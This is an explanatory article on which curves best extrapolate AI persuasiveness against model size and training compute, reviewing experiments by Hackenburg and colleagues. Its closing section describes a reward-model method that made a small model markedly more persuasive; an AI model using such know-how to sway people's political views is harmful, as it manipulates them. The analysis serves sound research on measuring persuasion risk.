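# Choosing a curve to extrapolate how AI's social capabilities grow with compute

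## Social capabilities, compute and the curves fitted to them

A social capability is an AI system's ability to influence or reason about people, such as by persuading someone to support a policy, negotiating a price or inferring what another person believes. The systems discussed here are mostly large language models, which learn to write by predicting the next word in very large amounts of text. Developers have improved these models at many tasks by making them larger and training them on more data. Researchers describe the improvement with scaling laws, equations that link a model's performance to its size or to the amount of computation used to train it.

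Forecasters want equations of the same kind for social capabilities, but more than one equation fits the data. In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured how far short political messages written by 24 language models moved readers' opinions. Their best-fitting curve, extended to a model a hundred times larger than the largest size they had assumed, implied a gain of about 1.25 percentage points. A different type of curve, which fit somewhat worse, implied a gain of perhaps 5 points. A campaign or an election regulator would treat those two forecasts very differently.

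### Measuring persuasion

Persuasion is the social capability that researchers have measured most thoroughly against scale. Researchers can score models on many other abilities without human participants by using a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Persuasive arguments have no such answers, and Hackenburg and colleagues argue that the only reliable measure is the change in attitude among real and varied people who have read or heard the model's output. This makes each data point expensive. Their message experiment needed 25,982 American adults. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues in *Science* in December 2025, reports later experiments on live conversations that needed 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Researchers have a single outcome, measured in people and in the same units, for models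 whose scale varies by a factor of more than 10,000.

The outcome is the persuasion effect. Participants rate their agreement with a stance, such as "the U.S. should abolish the electoral college", on a scale from 0 to 100. The experimenters assign some of them at random to read a message from the AI or talk with it, and assign others to a control group that does neither. Then:

persuasion effect = average agreement in the exposed group − average agreement in the control group

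If the control group averages 50 and the exposed group averages 56, the effect is 6 percentage points. Because people are assigned to groups at random, the groups should differ on average only in their exposure to the AI. A negative effect means the message backfired. A 6-point effect could come from everyone moving a little or from a few people moving a long way, so it does not mean that 6% of people changed sides.

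The size of an effect also depends on the format of the experiment. In one of the conversation experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, moved people by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by about 3 points more. So the heights of curves for messages and for conversations are not directly comparable, even for the same models.

### Two measures of scale

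"Scale" can mean parameter count or effective compute. The parameter count is the number of values in a model that are set during training. Effective compute, as the conversation experiments use the term, is the total number of arithmetic operations used in pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk text. It excludes post-training, which later shapes the model's behaviour, for example by teaching it to hold a conversation.

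A rule of thumb connects the two. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, use the standard estimate

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is compute, N is the parameter count and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Two models can therefore sit side by side on one axis and far apart on the other. Llama3-70B, from Meta, and Qwen1.5-72B, from Alibaba, have almost the same number of parameters. But Meta trained its model on 15 trillion tokens against Alibaba's 3 trillion, so the Llama model has nearly five times the compute. Llama3-8B even has about twice the compute of the larger Qwen1.5-14B.

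A slope measured against parameters can't be compared directly with one measured against compute. Suppose a persuasion effect rises by 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in parameters. If developers raise parameters and training tokens tenfold together, compute rises a hundredfold, so the same gain is only 1.45 points per tenfold increase in compute.

Developers of the largest commercial models often publish neither parameter counts nor training compute, so researchers have to estimate them. For the message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues put GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic, at 300 billion parameters. They called this a conservative lower bound, and unconfirmed reports put the figure nearer 1.7 trillion. Assigning the two models larger sizes without changing their measured effects flattens the top of the curve, which strengthens the case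 for a ceiling. An error in estimating size or compute can therefore change the curve's apparent shape even if the effects on people are measured accurately.

"Effective compute" also has a wider meaning. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply the growth in spending, hardware performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency, and estimate that the product rises about tenfold a year. That rate is too fast for an axis that counts only pre-training operations, because it includes gains from better algorithms.

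### What a logarithmic axis does

Equal distances on a logarithmic axis represent equal multiplications (1, 10, 100 billion parameters), whereas on an ordinary axis they represent equal additions (1, 2, 3 billion). Researchers who study scale nearly always use logarithmic axes, because models with 70 million and 300 billion parameters will not fit legibly on an ordinary one.

The choice of axis changes a curve's shape. In the message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the persuasion effect rose by 1.26 points for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of the parameter count. A tenfold increase in parameters is about 2.3 such units, so it adds roughly 2.9 points. This relationship is a straight line when the parameter count is on a logarithmic axis. On an ordinary axis, it rises steeply at first and then more slowly, because a gain of 2.9 points takes 9 billion more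 parameters starting from 1 billion, but 90 billion more starting from 10 billion.

"Diminishing returns" and "a steady gain per tenfold increase in compute" can both accurately describe the same line, which causes confusion. Diminishing returns in this sense do not imply a ceiling, a level that some curves approach but never pass. A straight line on a logarithmic compute axis has no ceiling, but each further gain of the same size takes ten times as much compute as the last.

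### The curves

The table lists the types of curve that forecasters fit most often. In each formula, y is the measured ability (such as a persuasion effect), N is scale, t is time and L is the ceiling. In the logistic and Gompertz curves, x can be time, scale or the logarithm of scale. The other letters are parameters that the analyst estimates from the data, and b is always positive.

| Curve | Formula | In plain words | Ceiling |
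|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | y = a + b ln N | Every tenfold increase in scale adds the same amount, about 2.3b. | None |
| Power law | y = aN^b | Every tenfold increase in scale multiplies y by the same factor, 10^b. | None |
| Saturating growth | y = LN/(K + N) | y climbs fastest at the start, passes half of L when N = K, and then creeps towards L. | L |
| Logistic | y = L/(1 + e^(−b(x − m))) | y follows a symmetric S, almost exponential at first and steepest at half of L. | L |
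| Log-logistic | y = L/(1 + (K/N)^b) | y follows a symmetric S once N is on a logarithmic axis, with half of L at N = K. | L |
| Gompertz | y = L·exp(−e^(−b(x − m))) | y follows a lopsided S, steepest at about 37% of L, with a long slow approach to the top. | L |
| Exponential in time | y = ae^(gt) | y multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. | None |

Several of these curves are special cases or transformations of one another. With b = 1, the log-logistic formula becomes L/(1 + K/N), which equals LN/(K + N), the saturating-growth curve. Biochemists call these the Hill and Michaelis–Menten equations and use them to model how strongly a tissue responds to a dose. Wang (2024), in *A more holistic view of the logarithmic dose–response curve offers greater insights*, explains that replacing the dose by its logarithm turns the Hill curve into the logistic. In the table's notation,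 substituting x = ln N and m = ln K turns e^(−b(x − m)) into (K/N)^b.

The parameter b controls how gradual the rise is. A log-logistic curve needs an 81-fold increase in scale to get from 10% to 90% of its ceiling when b = 1, and a 6,561-fold increase when b = ½. Saturating growth fixes b at 1, so an analyst who chooses it assumes that most of the rise takes place within two orders of magnitude (factors of ten). With a log-logistic curve, the analyst estimates b from the data instead, which adds one parameter to the fit.

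Every S-curve has an inflection point, where growth begins to slow. The height of this point relative to the ceiling depends on the formula. *Relationship between Modelling Accuracy and Inflection Point Attributes of Several Equations*, a study of tree diameters in forests, puts it at 50% of the ceiling for the logistic curve and about 37% for the Gompertz. If a forecaster correctly identifies that an ability has just reached its inflection point at a level of 10, a logistic curve implies a ceiling of 20 and a Gompertz curve a ceiling of about 27.

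The location of the inflection point also depends on the axis. A log-logistic curve with b = 2 has its inflection point at half the ceiling on a logarithmic axis and at a quarter of the ceiling on a linear one. With b = 1 or less, the curve has no inflection point on a linear axis because its growth slows from the start. A claim that an ability is "past its inflection point" therefore means little unless it specifies the axis.

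Persuasion measured on a 0 to 100 agreement scale has a ceiling. If the control group averages 50, no AI can produce an effect larger than 50 points, so a log-linear curve or a power law must fail eventually. But this ceiling does little to help choose a curve, because it is so far away. In the conversation experiments, frontier models (the most capable ones of the time) had an estimated effect of 10.6 points, and each tenfold increase in compute added an estimated 1.59 points. At that rate, a model would need almost 25 successive tenfold increases to reach 50. Forecasters disagree about whether people's resistance to persuasion sets a much lower ceiling, close enough to matter within the next few increases.

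The formulas alone don't show which curve to extrapolate. Vincenzi, Jesensek and Crivelli (2020), in *Biological and statistical interpretation of size-at-age, mixed-effects models of growth*, point out that Benjamin Gompertz devised his curve to describe mortality, and that biologists later used it for body growth because it happened to fit. They also note that a model of the underlying mechanism, unlike mere curve fitting, lets a researcher predict outside the observed range. So far, curves of persuasion against scale have been fitted to data rather than derived from a mechanism. Language-model research offers some precedent for their shapes. Ruan and colleagues found that, within families of models trained in similar ways, summary measures of benchmark ability rise in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of compute. For error rates, which must stay between 0 and 1, they use a logistic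 curve in the logarithm of compute.

### From compute to time

Most people who ask for a forecast want a date, so a forecaster needs to know how fast compute grows to convert an amount of compute into a date. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes about 17 months and a hundredfold increase just under three years.

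If compute grows exponentially, then N = N₀e^(gt), where N₀ is compute today and g is the growth rate. Substituting this into the log-linear formula gives

y = a + b ln N₀ + bgt

which is a straight line in time. The slope of 1.59 points per tenfold, combined with fivefold yearly growth, comes to about 1.1 points a year. (A forecaster who mistakenly used the tenfold rate of Genewein and colleagues would get 1.59.) The same substitution turns a power law into an exponential in time. It turns a log-logistic curve into a logistic one, whose inflection point falls on the date when compute reaches K.

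When compute grows exponentially, social ability can grow slowly or quickly, depending on the curve that relates the two. Genewein and colleagues describe the same two possibilities for AI in general. If each equal step in capability requires multiplying effective compute by the same factor, capability grows only linearly while compute grows exponentially. If capability is proportional to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. They consider either outcome, or anything in between, possible.

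The conversion holds only while compute keeps growing at the assumed rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes this dependence explicit for a different ability, the length of task that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. It divides past growth in that ability by past growth in compute, then multiplies the result by expected future growth in compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the ability does too. If training compute slowed to 2.5-fold growth a year, the rate that Epoch AI reports for the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, the log-linear gain in persuasion would drop from 1.1 to about 0.6 points a year. On a chart against time, this would look like the start of a ceiling, even though the relation between compute and persuasion had not changed.

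### Choosing between curves that fit

Analysts usually compare curves using a few standard scores, where lower is better. AIC, the Akaike information criterion, rewards a close fit and penalises every extra parameter, so a curve does not score better merely because it is more flexible. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, works the same way, but its penalty grows with the size of the data set. A leave-one-model-out test measures prediction more directly. The analyst refits the curve without one AI model, checks how far it misses that model's result, and repeats this for every model.

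Two curves can do almost equally well on such scores. Wang fitted a logistic curve and a cumulative normal curve (the running total of a bell curve) to measurements of insulin response and found them nearly indistinguishable. Each also fitted data simulated from the other almost perfectly. Choosing the wrong curve matters little in that case, because the two stay close together over their whole length. The choice matters more for extrapolation when curves agree across the measured range but separate beyond it.

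With a persuasive effect of 10.6 points at the frontier, a slope of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute gives an effect of 7.4 points at one hundredth of the frontier's compute. These two values completely determine the log-linear curve and the power law, which have two parameters each. The log-logistic curve has three, so it needs a further assumption, here a ceiling of 12 points, roughly the level that Hackenburg and colleagues estimated for single messages.

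| Curve through the same two points | 1/100 of frontier compute | 1/10 | Frontier | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic, ceiling of 12 | 7.4 | 9.3 | 10.6 | 11.3 | 11.7 |
| Log-linear | 7.4 | 9.0 | 10.6 | 12.2 | 13.8 |
| Power law | 7.4 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 15.1 |

The curves are never more than half a point apart between the two fixed points, but the gap is 3.5 points at a hundred times the frontier. The assumed ceiling accounts for much of that gap. With a ceiling of 20 instead of 12, the log-logistic curve gives 12.2 and 13.7 points at the two larger scales, within about a tenth of a point of the log-linear curve, which has no ceiling.

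## The case for a ceiling: single persuasive messages

The main evidence that persuasion levels off as models grow comes from a message experiment that Hackenburg and colleagues ran in April and May 2024. They estimated that a single AI-written message can move opinion by at most about 12 percentage points, however large the model. This estimate came from an exploratory analysis, and the analysis they had committed to in advance showed no ceiling in the same data. The case for a ceiling therefore depends on whether the exploratory analysis deserves more weight.

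### How the experiment worked

Hackenburg and colleagues tested 22 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, from five families: Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon. The models had between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. All were base models, which have learned to continue text but do not reliably follow instructions. The researchers fine-tuned each one on the same 10,000 examples of instructions paired with good responses, so that differences in persuasiveness would not simply reflect how developers had fine-tuned their models. In a pilot with 2,325 people, they compared four versions of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, three fine-tuned on different public data sets and one fine-tuned by Meta, and found no significant differences in persuasiveness.

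They could not fine-tune the two commercial models, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, in the same way, and used them as their developers supplied them. So the uniform fine-tuning does not cover the largest models, where a ceiling would show.

Each of the 24 models wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues, such as work requirements for Medicaid, assisted suicide and foreign aid, for a total of 720 messages. The issues came from an earlier persuasion study, where the average views of Democrats and Republicans were moderate enough to leave room for movement. If readers had already agreed almost completely with a stance, no message could have moved them much, and the results would have shown a ceiling that had nothing to do with AI.

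Of the 25,982 participants, about 75% read one AI message, 5% read a message by a human writer, and 20% read nothing. All of them then answered four questions about how much they agreed with the stance. The experimenters assigned a quarter of the people who read an AI message to the fourteen smallest models and half to the four largest, or roughly 350 readers for each of the smallest models and 2,400 for each of the largest. Each message from one of the smallest models had only about a dozen readers.

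### The preregistered result

Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered their main analysis, meaning that they recorded the plan publicly before they had the results. It has two steps. For each of the 720 messages, they estimated a persuasion effect by comparing its readers with the control group, adjusting for party, ideology and political knowledge. They then fitted one equation to all the estimates:

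effect = 5.77 + 1.26 × (ln N − ln 37.9 billion) + deviations for the issue, the model and the message

Here N is the parameter count, and 37.9 billion is the average model size in the sample. A model of that size moved readers by 5.77 points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.07 to 7.48. The slope of 1.26 is equivalent to 2.90 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Its confidence interval runs from 0.65 to 1.87, or about 1.5 to 4.3 points per tenfold increase, so even the preregistered slope is uncertain by a factor of nearly three.

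The deviations in the equation are large. The slope varied between issues with a standard deviation of 0.87, which implies that a tenfold increase in parameters adds about 1 point on some issues and nearly 5 on others. Individual messages varied even more, with a standard deviation of 3.42 points after allowing for issue and model. Replacing an average message with one that is a standard deviation better therefore typically gains more than making the model ten times larger. Because messages vary this much, the average of 30 messages from one model would have a standard error of about 0.6 points even with unlimited readers.

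The slope held when Hackenburg and colleagues compared models only within their own families, and when they dropped the 70-million-parameter model, whose messages readers were much more likely to recognise as AI-written. They also added squared and cubed terms to the equation, which would have let the line bend, but neither significantly improved the fit. A ceiling would bend the line, so this is the strongest evidence in the study against one, although a gentle curve could easily go undetected in noisy estimates from 24 models.

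In a direct comparison, Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a model perhaps forty times smaller, and none of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the ten human-written messages. The Qwen result is weaker evidence than it looks, though it is often treated as the headline. The fitted line predicts a gap of about 4.7 points between a 7-billion and a 300-billion-parameter model. Qwen1.5-7B is one of fourteen small models with about 350 readers each, and some of the fourteen will land well above the line by chance. The line is the better guide to the typical gap because it pools all 24 models.

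### From a log law to a ceiling

In the study's first version, a June 2024 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues reported "a log scaling law" and concluded that further scaling "will not much increase" the persuasiveness of static messages. These claims are in tension, because a logarithmic law has no ceiling. At 2.90 points per tenfold increase, two more such increases would add 5.8 points, as much as the entire effect of the average model. Their pessimism about scale rested more on their explanation of why larger models persuade better, which gave a reason to expect the gains to run out.

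The version published in *PNAS* in March 2025 is worded more cautiously but makes a stronger claim about the curve. In the abstract, Hackenburg and colleagues write that further scaling "may not much increase" persuasiveness, and they now describe frontier models as "only slightly" more persuasive than much smaller ones, instead of "barely". They also added a comparison of five curves: log-linear, power law, saturating growth, logistic and log-logistic. The log-logistic curve fitted best, though its lead over all but the saturating-growth curve was modest. This comparison was exploratory, so the preregistration did not limit the analysts' freedom to try several methods after seeing the data.

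In this comparison, the log-logistic curve gives a gain of 1.25 points for a model with 100 times the assumed 300 billion parameters, and the power law gives perhaps 5 points. For a model with 10 times the assumed 300 billion, the log-logistic curve gives a gain of less than 1 point.

| Curve | Fitted to | Gain at 3 trillion parameters | Gain at 30 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-logistic | Individual attitudes | Under 1 point | 1.25 points |
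| Power law | Individual attitudes | – | Up to about 5 points |
| Log-linear, preregistered slope | Estimated effects of messages | 2.9 points | 5.8 points |

The last row comes from multiplying the preregistered slope. The power law gains less than the log-linear curve here, although it normally climbs faster when both are fit to the same data. This is because the rows come from different estimators, so the table does not compare the three curves on equal terms.

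For the five-curve comparison, Hackenburg and colleagues dropped the two-step method, which is hard to combine with more complicated curves, and fitted each curve by least squares to individual readers' attitudes. The curves now describe average agreement on the 0 to 100 scale rather than the difference from the control group. This changes how a power law behaves, making it almost a straight line when model size is on a logarithmic axis. Suppose that readers of a 300-billion-parameter model's messages average 60. To reach 65 at a hundred times the size, a power law needs an exponent of only 0.017, and a log-linear curve with the same starting slope reaches 64.8. The "5 points" in the published paper is therefore close to what a constant gain per tenfold increase in size would give under the same estimator, and is not the forecast of an accelerating curve.

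The change of method also affects how much each model counts. Least squares on individuals counts every reader equally, and half of the readers had seen messages from the four largest models. The two-step method lets models and messages vary at random, so 2,400 readers of one model do not count as 2,400 independent pieces of evidence about size. A curve fitted by least squares will bend to match the four largest models even if it then fits the small ones less well. If those four happened to do slightly worse than their size would predict, least squares would be more likely to show a ceiling. This may be why the exploratory analysis favours a bend when the squared and cubed terms did not detect one, although the two analyses differ in too many ways to be sure.

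Bocconi University, where the co-author Paul Röttger worked, published a summary of the study that was less cautious than the paper. The summary includes the sentence "If we know the ceiling, we can prepare", whereas the paper claims only that single-message persuasion "may soon reach an effective ceiling".

### How large were the largest models?

The largest open-weight model has 72 billion parameters, so the evidence on anything larger comes from the two commercial models, whose sizes are guesses. Suppose they outperform a 72-billion-parameter model by 1.8 points. If they have 300 billion parameters, the preregistered line predicts that same gain, and the result would look like steady growth. If they have 1.7 trillion, the line predicts a gain of 4.0 points, and the result would look like the approach to a ceiling.

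Hackenburg and colleagues ran the curve comparison again with both models at 1.7 trillion parameters, and the lead of the two S-shaped curves grew. They present this as a sign that the finding is robust, but that holds only if 1.7 trillion is the right kind of number, and there is reason to doubt that it is.

The article they cite for the figure, The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023), describes GPT-4 as a mixture of experts, a network that contains many alternative blocks, the "experts", and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. According to the leak, GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters, including 16 experts of about 111 billion each, and uses two experts at a time, so a little over 220 billion parameters would be active at any moment. The leak came from a report by SemiAnalysis, an industry analysis firm. SemiAnalysis also calculated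 that a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips could not run a trillion-parameter model at normal speed if every parameter were used, and put the practical limit at around 300 billion.

Hackenburg and colleagues define model size as the number of active parameters. By that definition, 300 billion is a good guess for GPT-4 and 1.7 trillion is the wrong quantity, so the extra support for a ceiling disappears. But the leak covers only the original GPT-4, not the Turbo version in the experiment or Claude 3 Opus.

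But active parameters may not be the best measure of size here. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) estimated the sizes of closed models from how many obscure facts they know, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Li reasoned that a model cannot work such facts out and has to store them, which takes parameters. Li calibrated the test on 93 open-weight models of known size and found that, for mixtures of experts, total parameters explained 67% of the variation in knowledge, while active parameters explained 41%. GPT-4 Turbo answered 72.2% of the questions correctly, the same as GPT-5.3, which Li's calibration puts at about 1.1 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 330 billion to 3.4 trillion.

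The case for a ceiling depends partly on what makes a message persuasive. If it is mainly command of facts, total parameters are probably the better measure of scale, which puts GPT-4-Turbo at a trillion or more and flattens the curve. If it is fluency and reasoning, the answer is less clear, because better training has kept giving smaller models more of those abilities. Hackenburg and colleagues also tried training tokens as a measure of scale and found that token count predicted persuasiveness far less well than parameter count. Their ceiling is a claim about parameters and cannot easily be converted into one about compute.

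Uncertainty about model size also makes it unclear how much growth the forecasts cover. The forecast gain of under 1 point at 3 trillion parameters would come from a tenfold increase in size if the 2024 frontier was 300 billion parameters, but from less than a twofold increase if it was 1.7 trillion. Models of about 3 trillion parameters have probably arrived since. Li's estimates for 2026 put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at about 3.5 trillion, though each could be off by a factor of three in either direction. Repeating the 2024 experiment with these models, on the same issues and with the same prompts, would test the forecasts fairly directly. The log-logistic curve predicts they would beat GPT-4-Turbo by about a point, and the preregistered line predicts about 3 points if the 300-billion guess is right.

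### Why persuasion might stop growing

A fitted curve that flattens is more believable if something explains the flattening. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for an explanation by scoring the messages on length, variety of vocabulary, readability, and the proportions of moral and emotional language. None of these significantly predicted which models were more persuasive. The only feature that did was a much more basic one they call task completion.

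Each message is scored from 0 to 3, with one point each for being legible, staying on the assigned topic and arguing for the assigned side. Two of the researchers rated 200 messages by hand and agreed on 96.8% of the judgements. GPT-4 agreed with the human ratings 96% of the time, so the researchers used it to score the whole set. Models that averaged 2 or less were not persuasive, and persuasiveness rose steeply between averages of 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher, and both commercial models scored 3. When Hackenburg and colleagues added the score to their main equation, the association between size and persuasion shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

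The simplest version of this account produces an S-curve with a ceiling. Suppose every competent 200-word argument moves readers by 12 points and every failed one has no effect. A model's average effect is then 12 points times the share of its messages that are competent. That share is near zero for tiny models, rises among mid-sized models, and cannot exceed 100%. A model that succeeds half the time averages 6 points, and one that always succeeds averages 12, which no larger model can exceed.

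This would be a good reason to expect a ceiling if it were true, but the evidence for it is thin. Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister this analysis either, and they ask readers to treat its conclusion as tentative. They did not randomly assign task completion or size to models, so task completion may only be a proxy for some unmeasured quality that grows with size. It is also hard to separate the effects of two closely related predictors with a regression on 24 models.

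The test is also so easy that every competent writer gets the maximum score of 3, so a model that argues brilliantly scores no higher than one that is only competent. The score can show that incompetent messages fail to persuade, but to forecast how persuasive larger models will be, we need to know whether a brilliant message would persuade more than a competent one. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus have reached the top of the scale, which means only that one source of improvement has run out.

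*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) compares four leading models on two issues. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most persuasive, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 came next at similar levels, and Grok 4 was generally the least persuasive. The order depends somewhat on the measure, as Grok 4 edged ahead of GPT-4.1 when the outcome was a yes-or-no answer rather than a rating. If only basic competence mattered, meaning writing on topic and on the right side, fully competent models should be about equally persuasive, so something else must separate these models.

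Size does not appear to explain why some of the four models are more persuasive than others. On Li's test of obscure facts, Grok 4 and GPT-4.1 scored almost the same, 76.6% and 77.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%. The comparison is rough, because Li warns that models trained to decline when unsure score lower than their size would predict, and Anthropic's models decline often. Still, the most persuasive of the four is not obviously the largest. This fits half of the ceiling account. Size may stop mattering much once models are competent, while differences in training continue to matter.

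*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) reports a similar flattening within a single family of models, Qwen1.5. Enlarging the persuading model from 1.8 to 14 billion parameters brought marginal gains, and sometimes slight losses. But the listeners were also AI models, and their size mattered a great deal. A 7-billion-parameter listener changed its position the most, and a 14-billion one hardly moved, whichever model was arguing. These results are weak evidence about people, and a forecaster should give them little weight compared with the experiment on 25,982 Americans.

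### A ceiling for models that nobody trained to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues did not optimise any model for persuasion. They trained the open models to follow instructions in general, and they think it unlikely that OpenAI or Anthropic had optimised theirs for persuasion. They accept that the 12-point ceiling could therefore be higher for models trained to persuade, and describe their findings as a possible lower bound on what single messages can achieve.

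The allowance may need to be large. In the later conversation experiments, published as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, post-training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by as much as 27%. Gains from conversations may not carry over to messages, but if the larger one did, a ceiling of 12 points would rise to about 18. This would not refute the log-logistic curve, which describes what happens when developers change only a model's size. But the ceiling would then depend on how developers train and prompt the model, so forecasting how persuasive AI will be in 2028 would require predicting those methods as well as the model's size.

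Developers might have trained the two commercial models to be less persuasive, which would make the top of the curve look flatter than it should and the ceiling partly a product of safety training. Hackenburg and colleagues think this is unlikely because both models complied with every request. They expect that a developer worried about political persuasion would train a model to refuse such requests, since training it to argue badly would make its writing worse in general. Their sample also leaned liberal, Democratic and female, but a more persuadable sample would mostly raise every model's effect together without changing the shape of the curve.

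The message format is a limitation that is harder to dismiss. A 200-word message leaves little room for whatever a larger model can do that a smaller one cannot, such as recalling the right evidence for a particular doubt or answering an objection. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that larger models might have persuasive abilities that a short message did not reveal. A conversation gives any such abilities more chance to appear, because the reader can push back.

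## The case for a steady gain per tenfold of compute: persuasive conversations

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated, in a preregistered analysis, that each tenfold increase in effective compute makes AI conversations 1.59 percentage points more persuasive. This straight line on a logarithmic axis has no ceiling, and it forecasts larger gains than the best-fitting curve for single messages. But the estimate is less certain than it looks, partly because the largest models in the experiments also differ in how their developers trained them to converse.

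### How the slope was measured

Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political stance before and after exchanging text messages with an AI that argued for it. Conversations could run from 2 to 10 turns and averaged 7 turns and nine minutes. In each conversation, the experimenters randomly gave the AI one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values or present facts. The experiments had 76,977 participants in total, counting people once for each experiment they joined, and 42,357 separate accounts took part.

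The evidence on scale comes from 17 models that had no special training in persuasion. The smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B, took about 7 × 10²¹ operations to pre-train, and the largest, xAI's Grok-3, took an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶, about 64,000 times as many. Hackenburg and colleagues trained ten open-weight models on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations, so that these "uniformly tuned" models would differ only in their pre-training. The other seven kept their developers' post-training. The ten include Llama3-405B, so the uniformly tuned models reach about the estimated compute of GPT-4o. In the message experiment, the largest uniformly tuned model had 72 billion parameters.

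As in the message experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues first estimated the persuasion effects and then fitted a line to them. They had 22 estimates because some models appeared more than once, and they gave each experiment its own baseline. They had preregistered the analysis of all models together and added separate analyses of the two groups later.

| Models | Estimates | Points per tenfold compute | 95% interval | Better at predicting left-out results |
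|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 22 | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 | Line, by 0.51 (standard error 2.54) |
| Uniformly tuned | 12 | 1.83 | 1.42 to 2.25 | Flexible curve, by 2.48 (standard error 1.33) |
| Developer-tuned | 10 | 0.32 | −1.18 to 1.85 | Line, by 1.21 (standard error 0.46) |

The published forecast uses the slope for all models. It gives a gain of 1.59 points for a model with ten times the frontier's compute and 3.19 points for one with a hundred times. The interval around the slope gives a range of 2.1 to 4.3 points for the hundredfold increase in compute.

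Forecasters mostly want to know about commercial models, which their developers tune, but the evidence for these is much weaker. Their slope of 0.32 would give a gain of only 0.6 points from a hundredfold increase in compute, with an interval from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 3.7. That interval includes both zero and the gain implied by the slope for uniformly tuned models. Ten estimates from models that differ in undisclosed ways cannot show whether scale still helps at the frontier.

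### A straight line or a bend

To look for curvature, Hackenburg and colleagues fitted a generalised additive model, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data. They compared its leave-one-out predictions with those of the straight line and kept the line unless the curve did significantly better, which it did not in any of the three comparisons.

The rule selects a straight line unless there is strong enough evidence of a bend, so it can select the line even if the line doesn't describe the data well. Across all models the two fits are effectively tied, since the line's lead of 0.51 is a fifth of its standard error. Among the uniformly tuned models, the flexible curve leads by nearly twice the standard error. This is the only comparison that holds post-training constant, and it somewhat favors a bend.

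The individual results suggest that the bend might be an S-curve. Qwen1.5-0.5B moved people by 1.2 points and Qwen1.5-1.8B by 1.7. Qwen1.5-32B, with 30 times the compute of the 1.8-billion model, reached 7.4 points, but Llama3-405B, with 47 times the compute of Qwen1.5-32B, reached only 8.7. The gain per tenfold of compute is about 3.9 points in the middle of the range and 0.8 at the top. However, Qwen1.5-32B's high score may be due to chance. The gain also falls within the Llama family, from 2.9 points per tenfold (between 8 and 70 billion parameters) to 1.0 (between 70 and 405 billion), but that drop is only about 1.2 times its standard error.

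So the experiments did not detect a bend, but they don't rule one out, because a gentle bend would be very hard to see. The log-logistic curve with a ceiling of 12 points, compared earlier with a log-linear curve through the same two points, stays within half a point of the log-linear curve across the top two orders of magnitude of compute. The standard errors for single models in these experiments are about 0.3 to 0.7 points.

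The pooled line could also look straight because improvements in post-training offset a levelling-off in the effect of scale. The models with the most compute are commercial ones, which have had the most elaborate post-training. If post-training is offsetting a weaker effect of scale, extrapolating the line assumes that post-training will keep improving fast enough to do so.

### What post-training does to a single-variable curve

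A curve of persuasion against compute predicts the same effect for any two models with the same compute. But the versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in August 2024 and March 2025 appear to have the same pre-training compute, and their persuasion effects were 8.6 and 11.8 points. The published difference of 3.50 points averages over every condition in the third experiment, including some in which the researchers had added their own persuasion training. Without those conditions, the difference is 3.15 points. At 1.59 points per tenfold, a gain of either size would take roughly 100 to 160 times as much compute.

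The comparison assumes that the two versions differ only in post-training, which outsiders cannot check. A pair of Qwen models mostly avoids this problem because both share the same 72-billion-parameter pre-trained model. The version Alibaba tuned for chat moved people by 8.7 points, compared with 6.3 for the version Hackenburg and colleagues tuned. Alibaba's version did about as well as Llama3-405B, which had 28 times the compute and received the uniform tuning.

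Scale also fails to predict how the commercial models rank in persuasiveness. In the second experiment, GPT-3.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had the same effect, 8.45 points, although GPT-4o had an estimated 15 times the compute. Grok-3 had the most compute of any model, but its effect of 9.05 points was well below those of GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o.

Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models specifically to persuade. Their most effective method used a reward model, a second AI trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. At each turn the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the reward model picked one. This raised the persuasive effect of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 5.9 to 9.0 points, a gain of 51%, and put it slightly ahead of the August 2024 GPT-4o. They conclude that people with little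 computing power could build highly persuasive systems. But the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the small model had help from a large one.

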